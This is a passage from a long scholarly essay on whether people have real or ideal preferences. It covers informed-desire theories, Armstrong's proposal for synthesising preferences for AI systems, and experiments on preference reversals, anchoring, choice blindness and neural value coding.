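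David Gauthier sets a weaker standard in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He calls a person's preferences "considered" if what she says she prefers does not conflict with what she chooses, and if her preferences are stable under experience and reflection. Someone who says she prefers tea but always orders coffee fails the first condition, and someone who refuses pineapple but would change her mind after one bite fails the second.

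### Mistakes without outside values

All four versions explain how a person's desires can be mistaken. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. We can call her desire mistaken without claiming that marriage is good or bad in itself, because she would lose the desire if she knew what the marriage would be like.

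This standard also keeps some connection to the person whose good is being judged. Railton wanted to avoid an account of someone's good that she would find "intolerably alienating". In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes a similar intuition that the ends by which we judge a life should not be completely alien to the person living it. Sobel thinks an unfamiliar good can meet this requirement. People in a strange town ask the locals where to eat, and they don't feel that an unfamiliar restaurant is being forced on them.

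A drawback of this account is that preferences no longer explain what people do. If the woman in the café ordered tea but would prefer coffee after ideal reflection, we still need her actual preference to explain her order. Defenders can reply that an ideal preference could move her, since she would act on it if she deliberated well. But Hausman's assumption that people choose what they prefer, which economists rely on to predict choices, would be false of her.

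Ideal reflection faces a further difficulty as a foundation for an account of preference. Railton's definition refers to what the adviser *wants*, but the theory does not explain what makes it true that the adviser wants one thing more than another. The answer might be a disposition to choose, a judgement, or something else. We therefore need another account of what a preference is, even if ideal reflection identifies which preferences to take seriously.

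### Why idealize?

In 2005 David Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize desires. It makes sense to change the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct. Similarly, Enoch argues that if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there is no reason to improve them first, except to get answers we already accept on other grounds. He allows that a subjectivist who openly aims to revise our ordinary understanding of value is in a better position.

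Sobel replies that idealization does track independent facts, but facts about the options rather than their value. In a careful ice cream test, tasters clean their palates between flavours so that each can find out what every flavour is like for her. The organizers can design the test without knowing which flavour anyone will like best. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, a desire for something else. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart, for example, wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available.

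This seems a good reason to want desires to be informed, but a weaker reason for the other improvements people often add, such as calm, consistency or freedom from bias. A calm person does not necessarily picture a marriage more accurately than a passionate one. Donald Hubin avoids the problem by giving authority only to desires that people actually have for things for their own sake. Information then helps them find the means to those things. On his view, the unhappy bride's disappointment is a sign that she never wanted this marriage for its own sake. The desires he counts can also explain what she did, but he has to say how to identify them when she sincerely insists that she wanted exactly this marriage.

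### Can one person know every life?

To compare two lives as Railton requires, the adviser has to know what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. Descriptions are not enough, because some experiences teach things that nobody could learn from a description. So the adviser must live the lives, or something very like them.

If she lives each life in turn and remembers them all, she will be unable to experience some of them properly. In Sobel's example, after many kisses she can no longer find out what a particular kiss would have been like as a first kiss. The same is true of a contented life in a remote village, if part of what it is like depends on never having known anything else.

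Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then experience each first kiss as a first kiss. But she would still have to compare the lives from some standpoint, and the person who remembers a thousand lives is unlike any of the people who lived them. If each of those people would have judged the lives differently, we need a reason to trust the judgment of the person who remembers them all.

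Gwern's summary of the debate, *Against utilitarianism*, includes several replies. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as we do when we compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks the adviser can know what a life is like without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Mark Murphy points out that a theory that requires less than full information might escape the objection. One reader of the summary proposed that if a person's equally well-informed selves disagree about which of two lives is better, neither is better for that person.

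These replies work for many comparisons. Another reader's example is that nobody needs to experience a thousand lives to see that a day with a good book is better than a day of being attacked by baboons. The problem remains for large choices between lives that would each change the person. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Krister Bykvist argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. He concludes that we should stop letting a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts remained the most plausible available, although he did not think anyone had answered all the objections.

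Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed adviser, even if possible, may lack authority. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, she holds that someone's good must connect with what that person cares about. A fully informed self could have become so different that the actual person sees no reason to listen. Rosati adds that people have ideals of the person they want to be, which may conflict with their present motives. A timid man who admires courage may not want advice from a better-informed version of his timid self. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that we can count the ideal among his motives, so his adviser would have it too. This answer works for the timid man, but not for someone whose adviser has dropped the ideal after learning everything.

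### Violin or fencing

Even a self who could hold all the information would have to receive it in some order, and that order could affect what she ends up wanting. Vivid acquaintance is supposed to change people's desires, and those changes can depend on what came before. The order would not matter if facts changed only her beliefs, because standard probability theory gives the same result whether she first learns that it rained or that the road is closed.

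Bradley describes a person who is deciding between the violin and fencing. Suppose she cares about two things, beauty and competition, and at first gives each a weight of 0.5. The violin scores 8 for beauty and 2 for competition, and fencing scores 2 for beauty and 8 for competition. She is going to hear a violinist and a fencer describe their lives fully and truthfully. People are often moved more by what they already care about, so suppose the violinist's account raises the weight of beauty by 40 per cent of its current value, and the fencer's does the same for competition. Each time, the other weight falls so that the two still add up to 1.

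| What she has heard | Weight of beauty | Weight of competition | Violin | Fencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| The violinist | 0.70 | 0.30 | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| The violinist, then the fencer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 5.48 | 4.52 |
| The fencer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.80 | 6.20 |
| The fencer, then the violinist | 0.42 | 0.58 | 4.52 | 5.48 |

After the violinist's account, the weight of competition is 0.3, so the fencer's account raises it to only 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42, and she ends up preferring the violin. If she hears the fencer first, she ends up preferring fencing. Both times she has heard the same two accounts, believes nothing false and makes no error in logic. Even if she hears the violinist, then the fencer, and then both again in reverse order, the weight of beauty ends at about 0.58 and she still prefers the violin.

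A defender could declare that ideal reflection has no such order effects. But then he has to say how strongly each account *ought* to move her, and he can't work that out from the facts about violins and fencing. He could average over the possible orders, but here that would make the two activities equal, which is a strange way to describe someone who would have a clear preference whichever order she followed.

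It seems better to attribute a preference to her only when every acceptable order leads to it. She then has no preference between the violin and fencing, but she prefers both to a hobby that scores 1 for beauty and 1 for competition, since they score at least 2 on each criterion. This leaves her ranking incomplete, and we still have to decide which orders are acceptable.

### Who chooses the procedure?

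That decision is part of the larger problem of separating a person's own reflection from interference such as drugs or flattery. Anyone who treats preference as a process of evaluation faces this problem, including the idealizer. The idealizer cannot solve it by asking which procedure leads to the right values, because on his view the right values are whatever the right procedure produces.

A theorist who defines preference by ideal reflection might let the person choose how to reflect. If she trusts her judgement more in a quiet hour than in a heated one, the judgement she reaches in the quiet hour counts. But her preferences about how to reflect can conflict or be badly informed, just as her preferences about drinks can. Some people would choose a procedure that stopped them from hearing any evidence against their present opinions. Saying that they would not choose it if they had reflected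 properly is circular, because "properly" refers to the procedure we are trying to identify.

If we require only that a person endorse the procedure after going through it, we exclude very little. Indoctrination that taught someone to love obedience would probably also teach them to be grateful for the indoctrination. Brandt instead allowed only facts and logic. This rules out indoctrination, but as the violin example shows, facts and logic may not determine the result.

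Perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to similar preferences, so the choice between them hardly matters. This is more likely for preferences between tea and coffee than for preferences between ways of life. Alternatively, a person could start with the methods she trusts now and use each to criticize the others. People do seem to reflect this way, but this approach gives up the idea that an end point defines her real preferences and becomes a version of the view that preference is a process of evaluation.

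### Street's constructivism

In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), the philosopher Sharon Street starts from the agent's present outlook. She proposes that something is a reason for the agent to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons, and that nothing outside that standpoint makes it a reason.

Some of the standards for this scrutiny come from what it is to make such judgements. Suppose a woman thinks she has decisive reason to catch the last train and knows that she must leave now to catch it, but says she has no reason at all to leave now. Street would say that if she is clear about all this at once, she does not really judge that she has decisive reason to catch the train, and has not just broken a rule someone imposed on her. So her own judgements, together with the timetable, give her a reason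 to leave.

Brandt and Railton ask how a person's desires would change under certain conditions, while Street asks what follows from the person's standpoint, given the facts. If a long course of vivid facts would turn an altruist into an egoist, her altruism fails Brandt's test. On Street's view, the altruist keeps her reasons to help others unless the facts count against helping, given something else she values. Street's account doesn't require anyone to live a thousand lives, and the order in which someone hears the violinist and the fencer matters only if it changes the standpoint from which she judges. Before she hears either, nothing she values favours one over the other.

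However, a standpoint can contain conflicts. If a woman thinks she should always keep promises and also that she should always protect her brother, and she cannot do both, either judgement can be used to criticize the other. Street can say that one judgement prevails if the woman holds it more firmly or if more of her other judgements support it. If neither prevails, there may be no answer about what she should do.

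Street also accepts that people with strange enough starting points have strange reasons. On this view, Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, has no reason to avoid it in advance if his indifference fits with everything else he values, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone when it comes. Street thinks he would be far less like us than the short description suggests. This subjectivist position is consistent, but it is about reasons. To turn it into an account of preference, we would have to treat preferring tea as judging that there is more reason to have tea, a judgement that the twenty-year customer who orders it from habit may never have made.

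### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, responded to these problems by admitting that someone has to make choices on the person's behalf. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he wanted an AI system to infer most of a person's preferences, using assumptions that people build into it. He holds that people have no finished utility function to discover, so the method has to construct an adequate one.

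The method starts with partial preferences, which occur in a person's mental model of a situation and compare two possibilities that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Each has a weight that reflects its strength. Since people have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, the method also counts the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions. It then extends each group of similar preferences to cover all situations, puts the groups on a common scale, and adds them up.

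People also have preferences about their preferences, and these raise or lower the weights. Suppose a woman's wish to keep her money has a weight of 5 and her wish to give it away has a weight of 3, but she also wishes she were more generous. If this doubles the weight of giving, giving outweighs keeping by 6 to 5. If it increases the weight by half, keeping outweighs giving by 5 to 4.5. Armstrong wants the woman's own trade-offs to decide such matters where possible, but somebody still has to choose how to convert the strength of a preference about preferences into a multiplier.

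Armstrong makes other choices openly. Questions must be short, because a long argument can persuade people of almost anything. Answers about extreme situations count for less. Wishes about what kind of person to be may need to be combined by a rule that gives a result close to the lowest score, instead of by addition. Addition rates being very honest (9) and hardly brave at all (1) the same as being moderately honest and brave (5 and 5), while the other rule rates it much lower. Preferences about preferences must form levels, so that none refers to itself. The final result must be a utility function because Armstrong expects utility functions to be more stable than other kinds of preferences when an agent can modify itself.

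In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Stuart Armstrong tried the method on a simple agent with contradictory preferences and found that there might be a cleaner way to combine them. He hopes that different reasonable choices would all lead to acceptable results. He also expects that many people would answer "no!" when told what they really prefer.

Unlike ideal reflection, Armstrong's proposal does not ask what the woman would think after learning everything, and it discards answers that she would give only after long persuasion. A philosopher who cares a great deal about consistency will get consistent values because she wants them, and a cruel person will get cruel values. The partial preferences are meant to be facts about the person, but the designer partly constructs the complete ranking, so it can guide a machine without describing what she preferred all along.

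### Settling for informed preferences

In his 2025 defence of preference theories of welfare, Fumagalli also rejects the appeal to ideal preferences as untenable. These are the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He distinguishes them from actual preferences and from informed preferences, which require only accurate information, careful judgement and reasonable consistency. How much of each they require can vary with the person and the choice.

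The economist Robert Sugden and others object that theories defining preferences as the outcome of ideal reflection imagine a rational agent inside each person, whose consistent preferences the person fails to act on because of errors. Psychology gives no general reason to believe this agent exists. But if informed preferences are hypothetical, it is unclear why they should matter to the actual person. Fumagalli replies that we can state the conditions for an informed preference without referring to inner agents.

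He illustrates this with B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's method. Under this method, one option is unambiguously better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, the method leaves the ranking open, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding of the options. For example, if a woman would pay between $20 and $35 for a fencing lesson, depending on how the offer is presented, an economist can report that range without claiming that one figure is her true valuation.

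This is a sensible way to evaluate policies, and it avoids Sobel's problem of knowing every life. But it is less clear that Fumagalli can justify the conditions in a way a subjectivist could accept. He argues that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people more of what matters to their welfare. This is true by definition if their welfare just is the satisfaction of those preferences, and otherwise he needs another standard. He could appeal to people's own goals, which misinformation often prevents them from achieving, but he would still need a way to weigh goals that conflict.

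Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that the correct weighting of costs and benefits is unavoidably subjective. Fumagalli replies that they presuppose a radical form of subjectivism, which faces serious objections. A subjectivist who believes that the agent's own evaluations are the only source of value cannot give that reply. She has to find the weights in those evaluations, and Bernheim thinks that people often combine the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose.

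## Do people have a ranking before they are asked?

If Bernheim is right, people may often have no ranking before they choose. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have defended a strong version of this idea since the 1970s. On their view, people construct many of their preferences while answering a question, in a way that depends on what the question asks for. Two questions about the same options can therefore produce opposite preferences. In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the rival "discovered preference hypothesis", according to which people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to concentrate before they act on them.

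Both sides expect people to answer unfamiliar questions erratically at first. If Plott is right, these inconsistencies should fade as people repeat a task with money at stake, and their answers to different questions should converge on one ranking. But if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, people's answers to each question could become steady while their answers to different questions still conflict.

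### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets like this one, with a safe bet and a long shot worth almost the same on average.

| Bet | If she wins | If she loses | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
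| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

If a single utility function governs all of people's answers, they should put the higher price on whichever bet they would choose. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the safe bet and the long shot in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had chosen the safe bet, later asking more for the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preferences just as strong in the choices they later reversed as in the others, so they were not indifferent when they chose.

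Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for everything else, but not by enough. Reducing it too little hardly matters for the safe bet, which almost always pays its prize. On average, the students asked 7 cents less than the expected value for safe bets and $3.56 more than it for long shots. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, because people can compare the two chances and the two prizes directly. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this explanation. The size of the possible losses influenced only which bet people chose, and the relative size of the prizes influenced only the prices they set.

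In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later released a transcript of an interview with one student. All three times, he chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. If he would pay what he thinks a bet is worth, the experimenter can sell him the second bet for 550 points, swap it for the first, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 fewer points.

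The experimenters interviewed eleven students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. Another student said his assessment of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

### Attempts to remove the effect

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Plott and his fellow economist David Grether set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that the students had little reason to think hard or had misunderstood the task. But among people paid a flat fee, about 56 per cent of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot, and the figure was about 70 per cent among people playing for real money.

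Someone whose preferences reverse might make choices that run in a circle, or she might choose consistently but set prices by a different method. The reversal alone does not show which. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) separated these possibilities by adding a cash option between the two prices. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.60 and the long shot at $6. We can then ask her to choose between each bet and $3.80 in cash.

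| Her choices | Diagnosis | Approximate share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| The long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safe bet | Her choices form a cycle | 10% |
| The cash over either bet | She overpriced the long shot | 66% |
| Either bet over the cash | She underpriced the safe bet | 6% |
| The cash over the long shot, and the safe bet over the cash | She did both | 18% |

About nine in ten reversals came from a difference between pricing and choosing. Tversky and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to payoffs when they answer in money, because payoffs, unlike probabilities, are already in money.

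*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) points out two weaknesses in this test. The payment scheme rewarded people for putting their prices in the right order but not for stating exact values. Because the experimenters used only a few preset sums, they could also easily have missed the narrow range in which a particular person's choices formed a cycle. People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, which can look like a cycle.

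Loomes and Pogrebna's own experiment allowed for all this. The safe bet was an 80 per cent chance of £12, and the long shot was a 25 per cent chance of £50. Each of the 184 participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and each of eight guaranteed sums, from £4 to £11, four times. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum that each person would choose over each bet half the time. These estimates conflicted with the person's usual choice between the bets in only 13 cases, 12 of them in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic had found.

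The same people also valued each bet directly, by moving a slider to the amount of money they considered as good as the bet. This time, 117 people reversed in the usual direction and one in the other. Eighty-five people valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, but chose the safe bet all eight times.

These results count against Plott's prediction, because people's answers did not converge even though they alternated between the two tasks for the whole session with money at stake. The results also count against the idea that people have nothing like a ranking until someone asks. People's choices were noisy but mostly fitted a ranking, and their valuations were orderly too. People who set a high value on one long shot nearly always set a high value on another (the rank correlation was 0.92), but the value someone set on a long shot was a poor guide to the value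 implied by their choices (0.17). People seem to have two fairly reliable methods of evaluation. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call the answer from either method the true preference.

Evidence from markets fits Plott's view better. According to Collins and James (2015), James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals in 1996 by using repeated auctions with feedback. However, bidders in an auction also see what other people pay. Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later found that bids drift towards the last market price even when that price contains no information about what the item is worth to the bidder. A market can therefore make people's choices consistent without helping them discover their own preferences.

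### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that even the prices people put on ordinary goods can depend on an irrelevant number. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

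The students' prices were nevertheless in a sensible order. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay something between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. If her digits are 25 and she happens to agree to buy the ordinary wine for $25, she remembers this when asked about the better wine and reasons that it must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent with her first, which could easily have been different.

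Inferring a stable ranking from consistent purchases could be a mistake. A shopper who remembers what she has bought and tries not to contradict herself could pass Afriat's test even if her first purchase was an accident.

How strongly irrelevant numbers affect prices is less certain. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant noise to 132 people and asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The averages were about 25 and 20 cents, so the proportional difference was roughly half as large, and it was not statistically significant. The original analysis had capped the highest answers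 at just over a dollar, and without that cap the difference in the Bologna data disappeared.

Maniadis and colleagues warn against relying on one small experiment, including their own. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson went further in a 2013 blog post, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, arguing that the new results were "entirely consistent" with the original ones. The plausible range for the effect in Bologna, about −4 to 15 cents, does overlap with the range for the original.

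In the review *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis reports a moderate anchoring effect across 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. The effect was smaller than early studies found, and weaker when the anchor was a random number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which is not limited to prices, finds a large effect overall but a reduced or null one for random numbers. The reviews disagree about whether financial incentives make a difference. The random-number results matter most here because a suggested price that is not random may give people a reasonable hint about what a thing is worth, while social security digits do not. The best evidence for arbitrary valuation therefore comes from experiments with random numbers, where the effect tends to be weakest, and the keyboard prices probably exaggerate it.

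### Defending a choice one did not make

Memory may keep people consistent, but they do not always remember what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials he used a conjuror's trick to give them the rejected photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes citing a feature that their original choice lacked, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

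The researchers later tried the trick on supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half of the switches.

These experiments are strong evidence against taking people's explanations as reports of what moved them, but weaker evidence that people had no preference. A shopper may really have liked the cinnamon-apple jam better, then trusted the experimenter and found something to praise in the grapefruit. But in a follow-up study, people who had accepted a switched face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Any preference they started with was weak enough for a false belief about their own choice to change it. The woman in the café would presumably notice a switch between coffee and tea.

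### Two models without stored values

If people do not look up their values, they need some other way of answering. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed one, called query theory, to explain why people who have been given a mug ask more to part with it than others think it is worth. According to the theory, someone valuing the mug proceeds as follows.

1. She breaks the task into questions that she puts to her memory, such as "why keep the mug?" and "why take the money?"
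2. She answers them one at a time. The situation determines the order, and an owner starts with reasons to keep what she has.
3. Recalling the answers to one question makes it harder to recall answers to the next.
4. Her valuation reflects the balance of the reasons she has recalled.

Suppose anyone could think of five reasons to want a mug and five to prefer the money, but after listing one kind can recall only two of the other. An owner who starts with reasons to keep the mug then has five of those and two to take the money, while someone who is offered a mug and starts with the money has the reverse. If the mug is worth $4 when the reasons balance, and each extra reason moves the price by 50 cents, the owner wants $5.50 and the other person values it at $2.50. Neither has made a mistake in adding up her reasons. Johnson and his colleagues tested the theory by telling people which kind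 of reason to list first. When owners began with reasons to take the money and the others began with reasons to want the mug, the usual gap between their prices disappeared.

Decision by sampling, a theory published by Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown in 2006, also explains choice without reasons. A person judges an amount by drawing a few comparable amounts from memory or her surroundings and counting how many it exceeds. Suppose the woman in the café is looking at a $4 coffee and a $2.20 tea, and remembers paying $1, $2, $2.50, $3 and $6 for drinks. The coffee costs more than four of these and the tea more than two, so she judges their prices as 4/5 and 2/5. After a week in an expensive hotel, she might remember $2, $5, $6, $7 and $8 instead. She would then judge both prices as 1/5, so the tea would no longer seem cheaper, and her choice may change even though the menu and her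 taste in drinks have not.

The model could also explain why an extra dollar matters less to the rich, as Bernoulli observed. Small sums are far more common than large ones, so going from $10 to $20 overtakes more remembered amounts than going from $1,010 to $1,020. In 2015 Stewart and two colleagues reported that changing the sums in the questions changed the shape of the utility function fitted to people's choices. Despoina Alempaki and colleagues reproduced this result in 2019 but explained it differently, so the result doesn't show that people sample from memory.

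Both models still assume that people have some preferences or judgments before they are asked. Someone who samples prices has to recognize that $4 is more than $3 and prefer to pay less, and someone who lists reasons to keep a mug has to regard them as reasons. The models remove the stored figure for how much each option is worth overall, and the overall values people gave were also what varied most in the experiments with bets and keyboards.

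### Does the brain compute value?

Neuroscientists have looked for that figure directly. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey took one drop of grape juice as readily as three drops of apple, some cells responded equally to whichever of the two it chose. This suggests that those cells tracked the drink's value to the monkey rather than its type or amount.

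In a 2021 paper, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that such findings do not establish that the brain computes value at all. An animal can learn to choose well without estimating what its options are worth. If a rat's tendency to press a lever grew stronger each time pressing it produced food, the rat would come to favour the better lever. Hayden and Niv added that many other things vary with value in these experiments, including how much attention an offer attracts and how vigorously the animal is about to act, so a cell that appears to track value could be tracking one of these instead.

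Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory had already published the best evidence on the other side. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues passed a weak electric current through a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex while it was considering an offer, which made the monkey predictably more likely to choose particular offers. A stronger current made its choices more erratic. These results rule out the suggestion that cells in this area merely register a decision made elsewhere. But a sceptic can answer that the current would have the same effect if it drew the monkey's attention to one juice, or strengthened a learned tendency to pick it.

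Even if Padoa-Schioppa is right, the monkeys may not have had a ranking before the experimenter offered them juice. The cells respond to offers that are present, and they adjust their responses to the range of amounts available in the session. A brain could compute values on a common scale every time it faced a choice without storing any of them. Conversely, Hayden and Niv's rat has no values but has a stable disposition to press the left lever, and Guala would count that disposition as a preference.

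### "What does a person such as I do?"

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Google DeepMind, try to explain decisions without values. They propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In a typical decision, a person works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, asks what such a person does in such a situation, and does it. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that people literally talk to themselves like this.

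In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her observation enters a temporary workspace and calls up relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and that she likes apples. A network trained on her culture's language and habits receives all this with the question "What does Alice do next?" The likely completion is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't need a memory that plates are inedible, because the network already learned that in training. The episode then goes into her memory and can influence what she does next time.

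According to this theory, weighing consequences and choosing the best option is another pattern that people learn to complete when their community expects it. Preferences result from the same process. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives change what people do, but think their theory can explain this and everything else that utility explains. They conclude that their theory is better because it is simpler, as it doesn't start with a reward, utility function or preference relation.

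An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), argues for this on the grounds that the theory never has to define a quantity that people maximize and that it explains where tastes come from. For example, someone who comes to see himself as the sort of person who listens to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music will choose it when he gets the chance, whereas an economist would have to add that taste to the model by hand.

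Leaving out utility shortens the list of assumptions, but the network that replaces it is enormously complicated. According to the 2024 version, pattern completion matches the predictions of utility theory only if the network is powerful enough, and such a network could complete almost any pattern. If we assume that the tea and coffee shopper always wants more, utility theory rules out behaviour such as her inconsistent purchases, while pattern completion doesn't rule out any such behaviour until someone specifies the network. It is no surprise that Lichtenstein and Slovic's students answered "Which bet would I play?" and "What would I ask for this ticket?" differently, since these are different questions, but nothing in the general theory implies that the long shot should get the higher price.

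Leibo and colleagues could fix the network's parameters by training it on a culture's records before testing it on anyone's choices. The theory would then make definite predictions. It would be simple in that the modeller makes few decisions by hand, but it would still have many adjustable parts.

The argument about the origin of tastes works against economists who treat tastes as fixed, but not against utility itself, because the axioms do not concern how people acquire their preferences. If Alice completes her preferences consistently enough, a representation theorem guarantees that some utility function describes them. The subjectivist and procedural accounts therefore differ only on what produces her choices.

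The example also still includes a preference, because one of Alice's memories is that she likes to eat apples. Leibo and colleagues can reply that this memory is a sentence, not a quantity, and that it came from earlier episodes and from what people have told her. But the sentence may be false. If Alice has believed since childhood that she likes apples, but grimaces whenever she eats one, we would not say she likes them just because the sentence is in her memory. The theory may well describe how people often decide, especially about manners and customs, which it was designed to explain. Leibo and colleagues also claim that it is simpler than utility maximization, but this has not been established.

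### An agent inside the agent?

Many economists accept most of the experimental evidence but still believe that people have consistent underlying preferences and that errors prevent them from acting on these preferences. Some have devised ways to recover them. In 2001, for example, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for medical decisions. They assumed that patients overreact to losses and misjudge probabilities, estimated by how much, and removed these effects from the patients' answers to produce a utility function that could guide the patients' doctors.

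Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden objected in 2016 that this approach, like ideal reflection, imagines a rational agent inside each person. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Someone with his tastes but with perfect information, attention and self-control might still want cake more when it is at the front. That would not be an error of reasoning, so removing errors would not reveal whether he really prefers cake or fruit.

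In the same year, Hausman answered that economists need only identify particular mistakes, such as a false belief or a miscalculation, and ask what the person would prefer without them. This need not produce a complete ranking.

One case from Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews fits Hausman's answer. A student had asked too much for a bet he had 7 chances in 36 of winning. When the experimenter pointed this out, he admitted, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". He had overlooked something he himself thought relevant, so we can call his price a mistake without describing any inner agent. But Hausman's answer works only where someone has made a mistake. It doesn't help with the cafeteria customer, or with the student who agreed to buy wine for $25 when she could as easily have refused. If their preferences depend on the arrangement of the counter or on two digits, and they have overlooked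 nothing, it is sensible to conclude that they have no settled preference on the matter. This supports Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's view of these cases, but it doesn't show that consistent preferences are always a fiction.

### Bets and breakfast

Most of this evidence concerns things that people had rarely or never evaluated, such as a ticket for an unusual bet, a payment for hearing a noise, or a stranger's face. It would be surprising if they had a ready answer. The discovered preference hypothesis should do better where people have made the same kind of choice many times and experienced the results.

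List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were about as willing to swap an item they had just been given as to keep it, while inexperienced traders usually kept it. Query theory can explain this too, if traders learn to ask themselves about the other item first. But experience with gambling did not prevent preference reversals in a casino version of the betting experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that people betting their own money in Las Vegas reversed their preferences as the students had. Gamblers often choose between bets but seldom have to name a price for one.

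That may be why familiarity with a product is not enough. The business students had surely drunk wine and used keyboards before, but few of them can have asked themselves the most they would pay for a keyboard. They could still rank it above a trackball, because that comparison resembles choices people make all the time. Similarly, a customer who has ordered tea every morning for twenty years probably prefers tea to coffee before the waiter reaches her table, and nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise. But she has never had to consider what chance of tea she would accept in place of a guaranteed coffee. She might answer 0.7 if the waiter asks her to name a figure, and reveal a different one if he offers her a series of choices.

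## What it means to fit a utility function to an agent

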